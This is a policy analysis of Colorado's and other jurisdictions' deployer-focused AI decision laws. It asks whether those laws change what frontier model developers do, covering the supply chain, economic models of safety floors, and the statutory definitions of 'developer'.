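# Do State and Provincial AI Laws Aimed at Deployers Change What Frontier Model Developers Do?

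## The laws, the supply chain and what would count as an effect

Since 2021 New York City, several US states and two Canadian provinces have adopted rules on how organisations use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, lend to or accept as a tenant. Most of these rules bind the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own decisions or services. Much of the software that deployers buy now runs on general-purpose models from a handful of model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those with the most capable models are called frontier developers. Most of the deployer rules place no duty on model developers by name, but may still affect them indirectly, because deployers need things from their suppliers in order to comply, and the suppliers need things from the companies whose models they build on. It is still unclear how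 far that pressure goes and whether it changes the models or only the paperwork around them, because there is little evidence either way.

### From the model to the applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job in Denver in early 2027. The employer uses résumé-screening software from a vendor, meaning a company that builds a finished product and sells it to deployers. The vendor built the software on a language model that a frontier developer trained and sells access to over the internet. The software sends the model each résumé with the job description and some instructions, and the model returns a score out of 100. The employer's recruiter opens the thirty applications with the highest scores. The woman's application scored 61, well below the thirtieth, and she gets a rejection email.

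Probably nobody at the frontier developer knows this happened. The vendor wrote the instructions, and the employer chose where to stop reading. The training of the model is usually called upstream and the applicant downstream, with the vendor and the employer in between.

Her rejection is a consequential decision, which generally means a decision about whether, or on what terms, a person gets something important. Colorado's current law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Prices and terms count if they are bad enough to shut a person out in practice. Advertising, routine scheduling and content moderation do not count. The law applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only where its output "materially influences" the decision, so trivial or clerical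 uses fall outside it. The score in Denver determined which résumés a person read, which looks like a clear case of material influence.

A harder case is a recruiter who studies every résumé, glances at the score and happens to agree with it. Colorado's interim draft rules of October 2026 presume that the score influenced the decision but let the employer rebut that presumption. Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this "conflates correlation with causation".

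The first duties fall on the employer, which must give notice before it uses such software. Within thirty days of the rejection, it must describe the decision and the software's part in it, and explain the applicant's rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. It must also tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and what personal data went into it. In one example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer tells a rejected job candidate that an automated system produced a score, and that the score counted equally with those of the human interviewers. Under the draft, citing "internal standards" would not be an adequate reason. If the software had inferred the applicant's socioeconomic status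 from her work history and address, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it.

The employer knows very little of this itself, so it has to ask the vendor. Colorado's law makes the vendor a statutory developer (this report's term for whoever a given law calls a "developer") and requires it to supply the intended uses, the known limitations, the categories of training data "to the extent known", and instructions for monitoring and human review. The vendor knows what instructions it gave the model, but it doesn't know in any detail what the frontier developer trained the model on.

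The August draft uses the term "midstream developer" for companies in the vendor's position and gives the example of a company that builds an application on other firms' language models and sells it to customers. Such a company would have to obtain the upstream documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on. Byte Back (2026), a blog of the law firm Husch Blackwell, points out that the statute contains no such category. The vendor now has a legal reason to ask the frontier developer for documentation, but whether the developer has to provide it depends on Colorado's definition of a developer, which covers some component makers and excludes others.

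### The laws so far

The table lists the early laws of this kind. New York City's is a municipal law, but it came first and has the longest record.

| Law | Adopted | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | 2021 | In force; enforcement began 5 July 2023 | Employers, employment agencies | Bias audit within a year before use of a hiring tool; notice to candidates |
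| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Never implemented; SB 26-189 replaced it | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | May 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Deployers, statutory developers | Notice, explanation, correction and human review; documentation from developers |
| Illinois HB 3773 | August 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employers | No discriminatory use of AI in employment; notice of use |
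| Texas TRAIGA (HB 149) | June 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers, deployers, state agencies | No AI built or used with intent to discriminate unlawfully; some disclosure duties |
| Utah AI Policy Act | March 2024 | In force since 1 May 2024; amended 2025 | Businesses and licensed professionals using generative AI with consumers | Disclosure that the consumer is dealing with AI, in some cases only on request |
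| California ADMT regulations | September 2025 | ADMT duties start 1 January 2027 | Businesses under the state's privacy act | Notice before use, access to information, opt-out or human appeal |
| California employment regulations | 2025 | In force since 1 October 2025 | Employers and their agents | No discriminatory automated decisions; records kept four years |
| Quebec Law 25, section 12.1 | 2021 | In force since 22 September 2023 | Enterprises that decide by automated means alone | Notice; on request, reasons and a chance to put one's case to a person |
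| Ontario job-posting rule | March 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employers with 25 or more employees | Disclosure in public job postings that AI screens, assesses or selects applicants |

These duties vary widely in how much a deployer needs from anyone upstream. An Ontario employer adding a sentence to a job advertisement needs to ask its vendor only whether the product uses AI. Utah's act also mostly requires users of the tool to disclose that they are using AI. Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI Here* describes the Utah act as generally covering commercial communications that use generative AI.

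Akin Gump's *Postponement of NYC Law Regulating Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2023) summarizes New York City's main requirement as a bias audit within one year of use. An auditor can do that by comparing selection rates between groups, without access to the underlying model. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller has since called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also commissions a study of how such tools affect employees. Quebec and Colorado require reasons, and reasons for a language model's score are much harder to give without help from the model's developer. AI Law Tracker lists Illinois's HB 3773 as in effect since January 2026. That law focuses on discriminatory results, so an employer there has reason to ask how a tool behaves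 as well as what it contains.

Most of the evidence about upstream effects comes from the period before Colorado's law applied. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reached further up the supply chain than its successor. It required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by the use of an AI system. A developer could earn a presumption of reasonable care by, among other things, giving deployers what they needed for an impact assessment and publishing a statement of how it managed the risks.

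None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and in a 2025 special session the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement while Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, told CBS News that the first "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The replacement dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, but kept notices, explanations, correction and human review.

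So for two years companies had reason to prepare for duties that then disappeared, and the duties that replaced them have not begun. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* commits the office to adopting rules before 1 January 2027, but they were still a draft in late October.

### Four kinds of effect

If questions from the Denver vendor and a few hundred others do reach the frontier developer, it could change its terms, its documents, its product controls, or its training and testing. These changes are ordered from shallow to deep, by how directly they affect the model's behaviour.

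Terms are the easiest to change. A developer could add a line to its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers and users may do with its models, forbidding hiring decisions without human review. It could also make the vendor solely responsible, by contract, for complying with employment law. Lawyers can do this in a week without changing how the model scores résumés. Such a change may even hurt the applicant if it reduces the developer's legal exposure and leaves the vendor with a duty it lacks the information to perform.

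The next kind of effect is a change in what developers document. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's uses, tests and limits (the longer versions are called system cards). A developer might start to report in these cards how its model ranks identical résumés under different names, or which categories of personal data the model was trained on. The model again stays the same, but the employer gets information it can use. Sometimes the developer will also have to run a new test to get that information.

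Product controls sit between the customer and the model. They include logs, restrictions on who may buy access, filters that block requests to rank applicants, and the option to keep a model version fixed. Fixed versions would be a natural response to Colorado's law, which lets applicants request the version number and requires statutory developers to tell deployers about updates likely to change a system's outputs in ways that matter for its intended use. A vendor will find it hard to provide the version number or the notice if the model underneath its product changes without warning.

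The deepest effects would be changes to how developers train and test their models. A frontier developer might test every new model for bias in hiring tasks and hold back one that fails, or train the model so that its scores depend less on a name or a postcode. Testing is the milder step, because a developer can measure a disparity, publish the figure and still release the model. A change in training affects the model's users everywhere, including those who never screen a résumé. xAI and the US Justice Department alleged this kind of effect, saying that Colorado's 2024 act would force developers to embed "state-enforced orthodoxy", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

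Depth in this sense does not measure benefit. A log that lets an employer explain a rejection properly could help the applicant more than a round of training that raises her score from 61 to 62.

### Telling one cause from another

Changes at a frontier developer are fairly easy to find, since policies and model cards are public, but it is harder to find out why the company made them. Suppose that in December 2026, a few weeks before Colorado's law takes effect, a developer's use policy forbids automated hiring decisions without human review. If the rule was already in the policy before Colorado passed any such law, the state did not cause it, even though the timing makes the connection look obvious.

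Other pressures encourage developers to make the same changes. The EU AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, and since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. A developer that improves its documents for vendors may have done so because of the EU law, even if Colorado employers also benefit. Discrimination law predates all these statutes, and a rejected job applicant can sue under it even in a state without an AI law. SB 26-189 confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's discrimination law. Large customers also send questionnaires for their own reasons.

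Federal policy pushes the other way. The Justice Department joined xAI's side of the Colorado case in April 2026, and a federal proposal in July singled out the 2024 act although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A developer that cut its language on fairness that summer may have been responding to Washington. Changes prompted by Colorado and Washington could also cancel out, leaving no observable effect.

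Four kinds of evidence help to separate these causes. Timing is the easiest to get and the weakest. It can show that Colorado's law didn't cause a change made before spring 2024, since legislators introduced the bill on 10 April and Polis signed it on 17 May, and hardly anyone can have acted in anticipation of it before then. It is much worse at showing that the law caused a later change, because other possible causes occur around the same time. For example, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's ADMT duties start on the same day as Colorado's.

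The repeal is a better test than the start date. A company that had prepared impact-assessment material for the 2024 act lost its Colorado reason for doing so in May 2026. If it then stopped, the act was probably why it had been preparing the material. A company that continued either had other reasons or hadn't got round to stopping. Inaction in the first months of 2027 will be harder to interpret, because a developer might reasonably wait to see how the law is enforced. The attorney general's office has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and the legislature funded the work assuming it would need less than half a full-time post.

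The wording of a policy can be better evidence of a law's effect. SB 26-189 exempts general chatbots from its definition of ADMT on two conditions: nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy prohibits the use of their output in such decisions. A developer can meet the second condition with one sentence. If that sentence appears in a policy after May 2026 and uses Colorado's term, the statute is the most likely source. California's regulations use "significant" decisions and the EU's act uses "high-risk" systems, so the adjective is some evidence of which law prompted the change. It is weak evidence on its own because Colorado's 2024 act also used "consequential decision", and a policy that adopted the phrase in 2025 was not responding to the 2026 law.

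A company's own statement can settle whether a law caused a change if it is specific, such as a change log that names the statute. Statements made while lobbying deserve less trust because a firm that wants a law repealed has a motive to exaggerate what the law would make it do. A forecast of costs also doesn't show that the firm changed anything.

Differences between jurisdictions are the closest thing to an experiment. Colorado requires statutory developers to document their systems for deployers, and California's ADMT regulations contain no similar duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). California gives people a right to opt out, subject to exceptions, and Colorado does not. Although both sets of duties begin on the same day, the type of change could help distinguish their effects. If vendors and model developers release documentation packs for deployers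 around January 2027, that would suggest Colorado's law had an effect, while opt-out tools would suggest California's regulations did. A feature or contract term offered only to customers in one state would be stronger evidence.

These tests work best on the shallowest effects, such as changes to a developer's terms, which can repeat a statute's words and apply in a single state. A trained model contains no statutory phrases, and a developer normally sells the same model everywhere, so any effect of a Colorado law on training would look the same in Denver as in Toronto. The best evidence of a change in training is likely to be the company's own account, checked against outside tests of successive models.

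## Why a rule on deployers may or may not move model developers

A duty on an employer in Denver could change a frontier developer's behavior in three ways. The employer and its vendor may demand more from the developer. They may pay less for a model that exposes them to fines and lawsuits. The developer may also find it cheaper to meet the strictest rule everywhere than to keep separate versions of its model. Deployers in a single state only partly meet the conditions for these effects, and in some economic models a rule on deployers makes the developer do less.

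### Customers who ask for more

A customer's request can change what a model developer does only if the customer needs something it can't produce itself, knows whom to ask, and matters enough to get an answer. Colorado's law creates a need for some things customers can't produce themselves, such as a model's version number and known limitations. But a vendor can meet many of its duties without the model developer's help, for example by comparing selection rates between groups or adding a screen for human review.

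The employer often doesn't know whom to ask. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises 2023 work by Cobbe and colleagues, who describe an "accountability horizon", meaning that companies see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. The employer may not know what to ask for either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand their own use of a system best but may be unaware of failure modes that companies further up the chain have found.

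The vendor is better placed, because it deals with the developer directly and can ask once on behalf of all its Colorado customers. Its influence depends on whether it could switch to another developer. If one developer publishes a document that vendors need, its competitors can easily match it, so demand from vendors could plausibly lead developers to publish better documents. Retraining a model costs far more, and a few hundred vendors with customers in one state probably can't force a developer to do it.

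Under EU law, some downstream companies don't have to rely on bargaining power alone to get help from a system's original provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company becomes the legal provider of a general-purpose system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate to help the company comply.

### Costs passed back up the chain

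Liability can affect the developer through prices even if nobody sues the developer. Suppose a vendor expects to lose $10,000 a year in fines and settlements because of the model's errors. It would pay up to $10,000 a year more for a model without those errors. If 200 vendors are in the same position, the developer could earn up to $2 million a year more by fixing the errors, so it has a reason to fix them if the work costs less than that.

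This only works if the expected losses are large, the vendor can tell which losses come from the model, and it can identify a safer model before buying it. All three conditions are poorly met in Colorado. Expected losses are probably small because the attorney general's office plans light enforcement. Losses are hard to trace to the model because a bad score may come from the vendor's instructions, and a bad rejection may come from the employer's cut-off. A vendor comparing two models may have no data on how either treats job applicants.

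Economists disagree about whether it matters who is legally liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's economics of accident law, which holds that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and that a party that isn't liable invests too little in prevention. On this view, a law that leaves the developer out weakens its incentive to prevent harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion for a developer that sells model access to several competing firms. If a regulator moves part of those firms' existing liability to the developer without increasing the total, the developer charges higher fees and safety investment stays the same.

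Tsoy's result holds only if the developer and each firm bargain over both the access fee and the firm's safety work. A vendor that buys access at a published price bargains over neither, so Shavell's warning probably describes it better. The EU relies less on pass-back. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software.

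### One standard everywhere

The "California effect" occurs when one state's standard spreads beyond its borders because companies prefer to build a single product. The name comes from California's car emissions rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the EU version as the "Brussels effect". Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, build on Bradford's work and describe the company's choice in two steps. The company first decides whether the regulated market is worth staying in. If it stays, it has to pay for a compliant product anyway, so it then decides whether selling that product elsewhere would earn more than selling a separate version there.

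They give five conditions that make a single standard more likely:

- a large market, served by companies that also sell elsewhere
- rules stricter than those of other places
- a regulator with the expertise and powers to make the rules work
- customers who keep buying when compliance changes the price or quality
- a high cost of maintaining separate versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 per cent of the world market for AI, while Colorado has less than 2 per cent of the US population. Colorado's requirement to explain decisions is stricter than most states' rules, but the state has few people to enforce it, and an employer that finds compliance too expensive can go back to having people read résumés. Developers of general chatbots can leave the regulated market especially easily by using the law's exemption for such products.

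The cost of separate versions depends on how early in production they have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late "forking". In one of their examples, Tesla made a cheap late fork by restricting Autopilot in Europe with a software update and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule that requires different training data may force an early fork, with a second model to train and maintain. Colorado's notices, explanations and human reviews are late forks, because the vendor and employer can add them to their own software for Colorado jobs without changing the model.

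But if a duty required changing the model, the developer would have a strong reason to change it for everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to identify regulated customers easily, for example from their internet addresses. That is harder for a developer whose requests all come from a vendor's servers. The vendor knows that the warehouse job is in Denver, but the developer may not. Siegmann and Anderljung also note that rules for regional industries such as credit scoring could spread through a shared foundation model if meeting them required changing the model itself.

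The record outside AI is mixed. EU chemical rules spread because the chemical industry is global, but EU metal rules did not, because metal producers are mostly regional. A 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, found that 58 per cent of popular websites offered Americans two rights from EU privacy law, to erase their data and to move it elsewhere. Websites can offer those rights without rebuilding their product, so the finding is stronger evidence about policies and controls than about training.

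California has a better chance than Colorado of setting a national standard. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, is effectively a national standard because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* criticises the law but agrees that its effects reach beyond California. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. But SB 53 binds developers directly, so it is weak evidence of how far rules on deployers would reach. California's ADMT regulations are a closer comparison, since they bind deployers in a state with more than six times Colorado's population. The two states impose different duties, however, so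 a company that wanted one product for both would have to meet both sets.

### A model in which a weak rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, work out how a developer would respond to a rule on the companies downstream. Their simplest model has two firms. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. The specialist combines the roles of the vendor and the deployer. The symbols below are theirs in simplified form:

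- b0 is the safety level that the generalist reaches, at a cost of c0·b0².
- b1 is the final safety level after the specialist's work, which costs c1·(b1 − b0)².
- c0 and c1 set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because of the squares, each further step costs more than the last.
- r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, so the product earns r·b1.
- d is the generalist's share of that revenue, and 1 − d is the specialist's.
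- f0 and f1 are the legal minimums, or floors, for the generalist's model and the final product.

The generalist's profit is d·r·b1 − c0·b0², and the specialist's is (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)². The regulator first announces the floors, and the firms agree on the split. The generalist then does its work, and the specialist finishes the product. If either firm withdraws, both earn zero.

Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist. Their Proposition 3.1 gives its best choice:

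b1 = the larger of f1 and b0 + (1 − d)·r/(2·c1)

The specialist adds the same amount of safety to whatever it receives, unless a floor requires more. It then adds enough to meet the floor if it can do so without a loss. It withdraws if b0 is below f1 − √((1 − d)·r·f1/c1).

The generalist anticipates this. Under Proposition 3.2 it has three options:

- do what it would do without any rule, b0 = d·r/(2·c0)
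- do the least that satisfies its own floor and keeps the specialist in business, b0 = the larger of f0 and f1 − √((1 − d)·r·f1/c1)
- withdraw.

It rules out any level that breaks its own floor or leaves either firm with a loss, and picks the most profitable option left.

In this example, c0 = c1 = r = 1, d = 1/2, and the split is fixed. With no rule, the generalist reaches 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The table shows the effects of different floors.

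| Rule | Generalist's level, b0 | Final level, b1 | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the generalist | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the generalist and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

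With a floor of 0.49, the generalist stops doing safety work, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule. Without a rule, each unit of the generalist's safety work raises the product's final safety level by one unit, and the generalist receives half the extra revenue. When the floor binds, the specialist has to bring the product to 0.49 however much safety work the generalist has done, so an extra unit from the generalist saves the specialist some work but earns the generalist nothing.

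The rule backfires when the safety floor is between 0.375 and 0.5. A generalist that does nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds its usual profit of 0.1875 once the floor passes 0.375. The product's safety then drops to the floor, and when the floor is just above 0.375, that is about a quarter less safety than the product would have had without the rule.

When the floor is above 0.5, the specialist would lose money if it did all the work alone. The generalist then does just enough to keep it from withdrawing, which is f1 − √(f1/2). That amount exceeds the 0.25 the generalist would do without regulation only when the floor is above about 0.93, nearly twice the safety level the firms would have chosen themselves. Above 2, the generalist can't make a profit either, so there is no product.

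Floors on both firms leave both better off than no rule. The firms could in principle agree privately to do the same extra work, but the law makes the specialist's promise credible. Without it, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised once the generalist had done its part. The generalist still does best when only the specialist faces the floor of 1, which gives a developer a commercial reason to prefer rules on deployers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) finds a similar division of gains, though it studies consumer benefit rather than safety. In its model, policies that make downstream firms compete on quality raise the developer's profit and lower those firms' profits.

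Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some floor below the unregulated level backfires. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the specialist keeps more of the revenue. If the generalist gets a fifth, that range runs from 0.45 to 0.5.

The finding that the generalist's effort falls to zero holds less generally. In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, the firms choose a new split that maximises their combined profit, and the generalist's share rises to about 88 per cent. The generalist then has to do more to keep the specialist from withdrawing, so b0 falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. The final level is still 0.49.

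### How well the assumptions fit

Treating safety as a single number with a legal minimum fits Colorado's current law badly, because requiring a notice or a human review doesn't hold the model to any particular level of safety. The repealed duty of reasonable care was closer to a minimum, so the backfiring result applies better to the 2024 act than to its replacement. Laufer and colleagues also simulate a version with two attributes, safety and performance. In that version, when only the specialist faces a safety minimum and the cost of improving one attribute depends on work on the other, the generalist invests only in performance and leaves the specialist to reach the minimum.

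The example also assumes that the specialist can add safety at the same cost as the generalist, but some properties of a model may be hard or impossible to add downstream. If the specialist's work costs four times as much (c1 = 4), a floor of 1 raises the generalist's level from 0.25 to 0.65, instead of to 0.29. A strict rule on deployers therefore affects model developers most where deployers and vendors are least able to add safety themselves, though a low floor can still backfire.

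The model assumes that enforcement is certain. If enforcement is light, a strict rule can lose its benefit while a weak rule still does some of its harm. Suppose the specialist can ignore the rule and risk a fine, and the expected fine is 0.01, about 5 per cent of its unregulated profit. It would then ignore a floor of 1, and the generalist would stay at 0.25. A floor of 0.49 would still backfire, because the generalist would need to supply only 0.14 to make compliance worthwhile for the specialist.

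In the basic model, every specialist faces the floor, but Colorado's rule covers only a small part of a developer's market. If the generalist sells one AI model to many equal specialists and the rule covers 2 per cent of them, a floor of 0.49 changes nothing, because the generalist would lose too much revenue from the rest by cutting its effort. A floor of 1 would still raise the generalist's level to 0.29, because such a small increase costs little. A floor of 1.5 would require a level of 0.63, which the generalist would provide only if the rule covered roughly 27 per cent of the specialists. So a small state might get a cheap improvement to everyone's AI model, but probably not an expensive one.

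There is also only one generalist, so a dissatisfied specialist can't switch to another. This may matter less than it seems, because Tsoy finds that when there are several developers and some cost of switching between them, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. A firm that uses a free open-weight model generally ends up with less safety, because no developer is investing in it on the firm's behalf.

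### A later model without backfiring

Tsoy disagrees with Laufer and colleagues mainly about whether a minimum safety level for downstream firms can backfire. In Tsoy's model, it never reduces the developer's investment or the safety of the final product. The developer first pays for safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers.

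Tsoy attributes the different result to the treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters most. In the earlier model, the firms fix the split before the generalist starts work, so the generalist earns nothing by saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge for part of the savings. It may still invest less than would be best for the industry because it receives only part of the benefit.

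Both results are theoretical, and neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy's model covers errors that more training data can reduce, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Erratic résumé scoring might be another such error.

Even if a rule on deployers doesn't backfire, it may not change what model developers do. Tsoy's formulas imply that if downstream firms already add some safety training, a higher minimum makes them add more but doesn't change the developer's investment. The developer invests more only if it was already doing all the safety work and the new minimum is above the level it had reached. A vendor that already tests and adjusts its own résumé-screening product would therefore bear the cost of a stricter rule itself.

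## How the statutes define who is a developer

Both of Colorado's statutes place duties on "developers", but companies that train general-purpose models are much less likely to count as developers under the 2026 act than under the 2024 act. The 2024 act covered almost anyone whose AI system was used in a consequential decision. Under the 2026 act, coverage depends more on what a company built, sold or knew about, and the act limits the duties of the companies it covers. The definition determines whether the frontier developer has any legal duty to answer the Denver vendor's questions.

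### The 2024 act

SB 24-205 defined a developer as a person doing business in Colorado who develops an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one. A system was high-risk if, once deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Any AI output was a substantial factor if it helped with the decision and could have changed the result.

These definitions depended on how customers used a system, regardless of what its maker intended. If an employer had used a general-purpose model to score applicants, the model would have become a high-risk system and the company that trained it would have been that system's developer. The act excluded chatbots, but the exclusion did not apply if the chatbot was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. xAI claimed to be a developer in this sense when it challenged the act.

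The act's definition of an AI system covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A model that a vendor calls over the internet seems to fit that definition, though one could argue that the model is only a component and the "system" is the vendor's product, with its instructions and interface. No court appears to have ruled on the point before the legislature repealed the act.

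The act's duty of reasonable care covered only risks from a system's intended and contracted uses, so a model developer wasn't responsible for everything its customers did. How much this protected a frontier developer would have depended on its contracts. Hiring was arguably a contracted use if the contract allowed any lawful business use, but it probably fell outside the duty if the contract prohibited hiring decisions.

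The act also required developers to give deployers and other developers documentation of their systems' training data, limitations and testing for discrimination. A vendor building on a high-risk system would therefore have been entitled to this documentation. A developer that learned its system had caused discrimination, or probably had, would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

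Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) calls the replacement "decidedly narrower" and lists the duties the legislature dropped. The new definition of "developer" may matter as much to model developers as the dropped duties.

### Three ways to become a developer under the 2026 act

The text that the Colorado General Assembly enacted relies on what Zweifel-Keegan calls "nesting-doll definitions". ADMT is technology that processes personal data and generates output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It becomes a "covered ADMT" when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. Under section 6-1-1701(8)(a), a person doing business in Colorado is a developer if it does any of the following:

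- develops a covered ADMT or makes one commercially available, for example by selling or licensing it
- develops a component "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" for use in a covered ADMT
- intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT so that it becomes a covered one.

Coverage under the clause on commercial products still depends on how customers use the product. A résumé scorer is covered if an employer reads only the top thirty applications, but may not be if recruiters barely look at the score. A company could therefore become a statutory developer because of a customer's choice.

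The component clause depends on purpose, and it more naturally fits a frontier developer whose model is part of a vendor's product. Any one of the seven listed links is enough, so the company doesn't need to have built its model for hiring. A page in its documentation that shows customers how to rank job candidates might bring the company under the clause. If the company offers its model for general business tasks and doesn't mention hiring, lending or the other covered domains, the clause probably doesn't apply.

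The modification clause mostly concerns vendors and deployers. A change now counts if it is deliberate and materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Under the 2024 act, a change counted if it created a new foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Retraining a hiring model in a way that made it more biased would have met the old test, but it doesn't meet the new one because the model is still for hiring.

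Some deployers worry that this clause could make them developers. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, asked the attorney general to confirm that deployers do not become developers by configuring a vendor's system in ordinary ways. The concern is reasonable, since a bank that sets up a general tool to rank loan applicants has arguably changed the tool's configured use.

### The exclusions

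A company that develops and uses an ADMT only for internal purposes is not a developer of it if the company doesn't let anyone else use it for consequential decisions. A similar exclusion covers research. A frontier developer that screens its own job applicants with an in-house tool is therefore not a statutory developer of that tool, but it is still a deployer and owes the applicants notices and explanations.

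The act also excludes a "preceding developer" whose system an unaffiliated party repurposes. If a company sells software that matches charity volunteers with weekend shifts, and an unaffiliated vendor adapts it to rank job applicants, only the vendor counts as a developer, because its changes gave the software a new use.

This exclusion is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A vendor that writes instructions for a model controls what the model does in its product, but it may not have "modified" the model, because the model's parameters stay the same. If the developer advertises the model for any business task, using it to score résumés does not depart from the advertised use. A developer that describes its model's uses broadly may therefore find the exclusion harder to claim than one that describes them narrowly. It is also unclear whether the original system must already have been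 covered, because the clause starts with a company that sells an ADMT and then refers to someone who modifies "the covered ADMT".

Model developers will probably rely most on the component exclusion, which applies when someone integrates a company's component into a covered ADMT without the company's "actual knowledge". A company that sells model access to thousands of customers often won't know what each of them has built. The act's rule on updates covers effects that a developer "knows or reasonably should know" are likely, but the component exclusion has no "should know" standard. A model developer therefore probably keeps the exclusion even if it could easily have found out about the hiring product.

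Read literally, the exclusion could even protect a company that markets a component to makers of hiring software, as long as the company doesn't know that a particular vendor has used the component. That reading would defeat much of the component clause, so a court might treat general knowledge of such uses as enough. The bill's history offers little guidance, because the version introduced in the Colorado General Assembly already had the same definition and exclusions.

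### Limits on what a developer owes

Section 1702(3) limits a statutory developer's disclosure duties to cases in which the ADMT was "marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold, or licensed" to materially influence consequential decisions. For these duties to apply, section 1702(5) also requires the developer to have either created the system for consequential decisions or become aware that customers are using it for them "consistent with the intended and contracted uses".

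Knowing about a prohibited use therefore doesn't extend a developer's duties to it. If a model developer's contract forbids hiring decisions and it learns that a customer is making them anyway, it probably owes that customer no documentation. *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), written by the attorney general's staff, also summarises the duty as applying to technology that companies market or advertise for such decisions.

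The condition in section 1702(5) includes uses that the developer "intended" or "documented", but the one in section 1702(3) does not. If a model developer's only link to hiring is a page in its documentation, it might be a developer under the component clause and satisfy section 1702(5) but still have no obligations, unless the page also counts as marketing.

Section 1702(3) also leaves open who must have done the marketing or configuring. Section 1707(5) limits developers' liability for discrimination to uses that the developer itself intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. So a vendor's configuration of a model might count toward the model developer's documentation duties but not toward its liability for damages.

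The most important gap for the Denver vendor is that the act requires a developer to provide documentation only to "each deployer", whereas the 2024 act also mentioned other developers. The Colorado Department of Law's official explanation, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), likewise describes documentation that developers owe to deployers. A vendor that only sells software therefore has no clear right to anything from the model developer. The employer may have such a right, but it often won't know whom to ask. It is also debatable whether a company that made one component has "developed" the finished system under section 1702.

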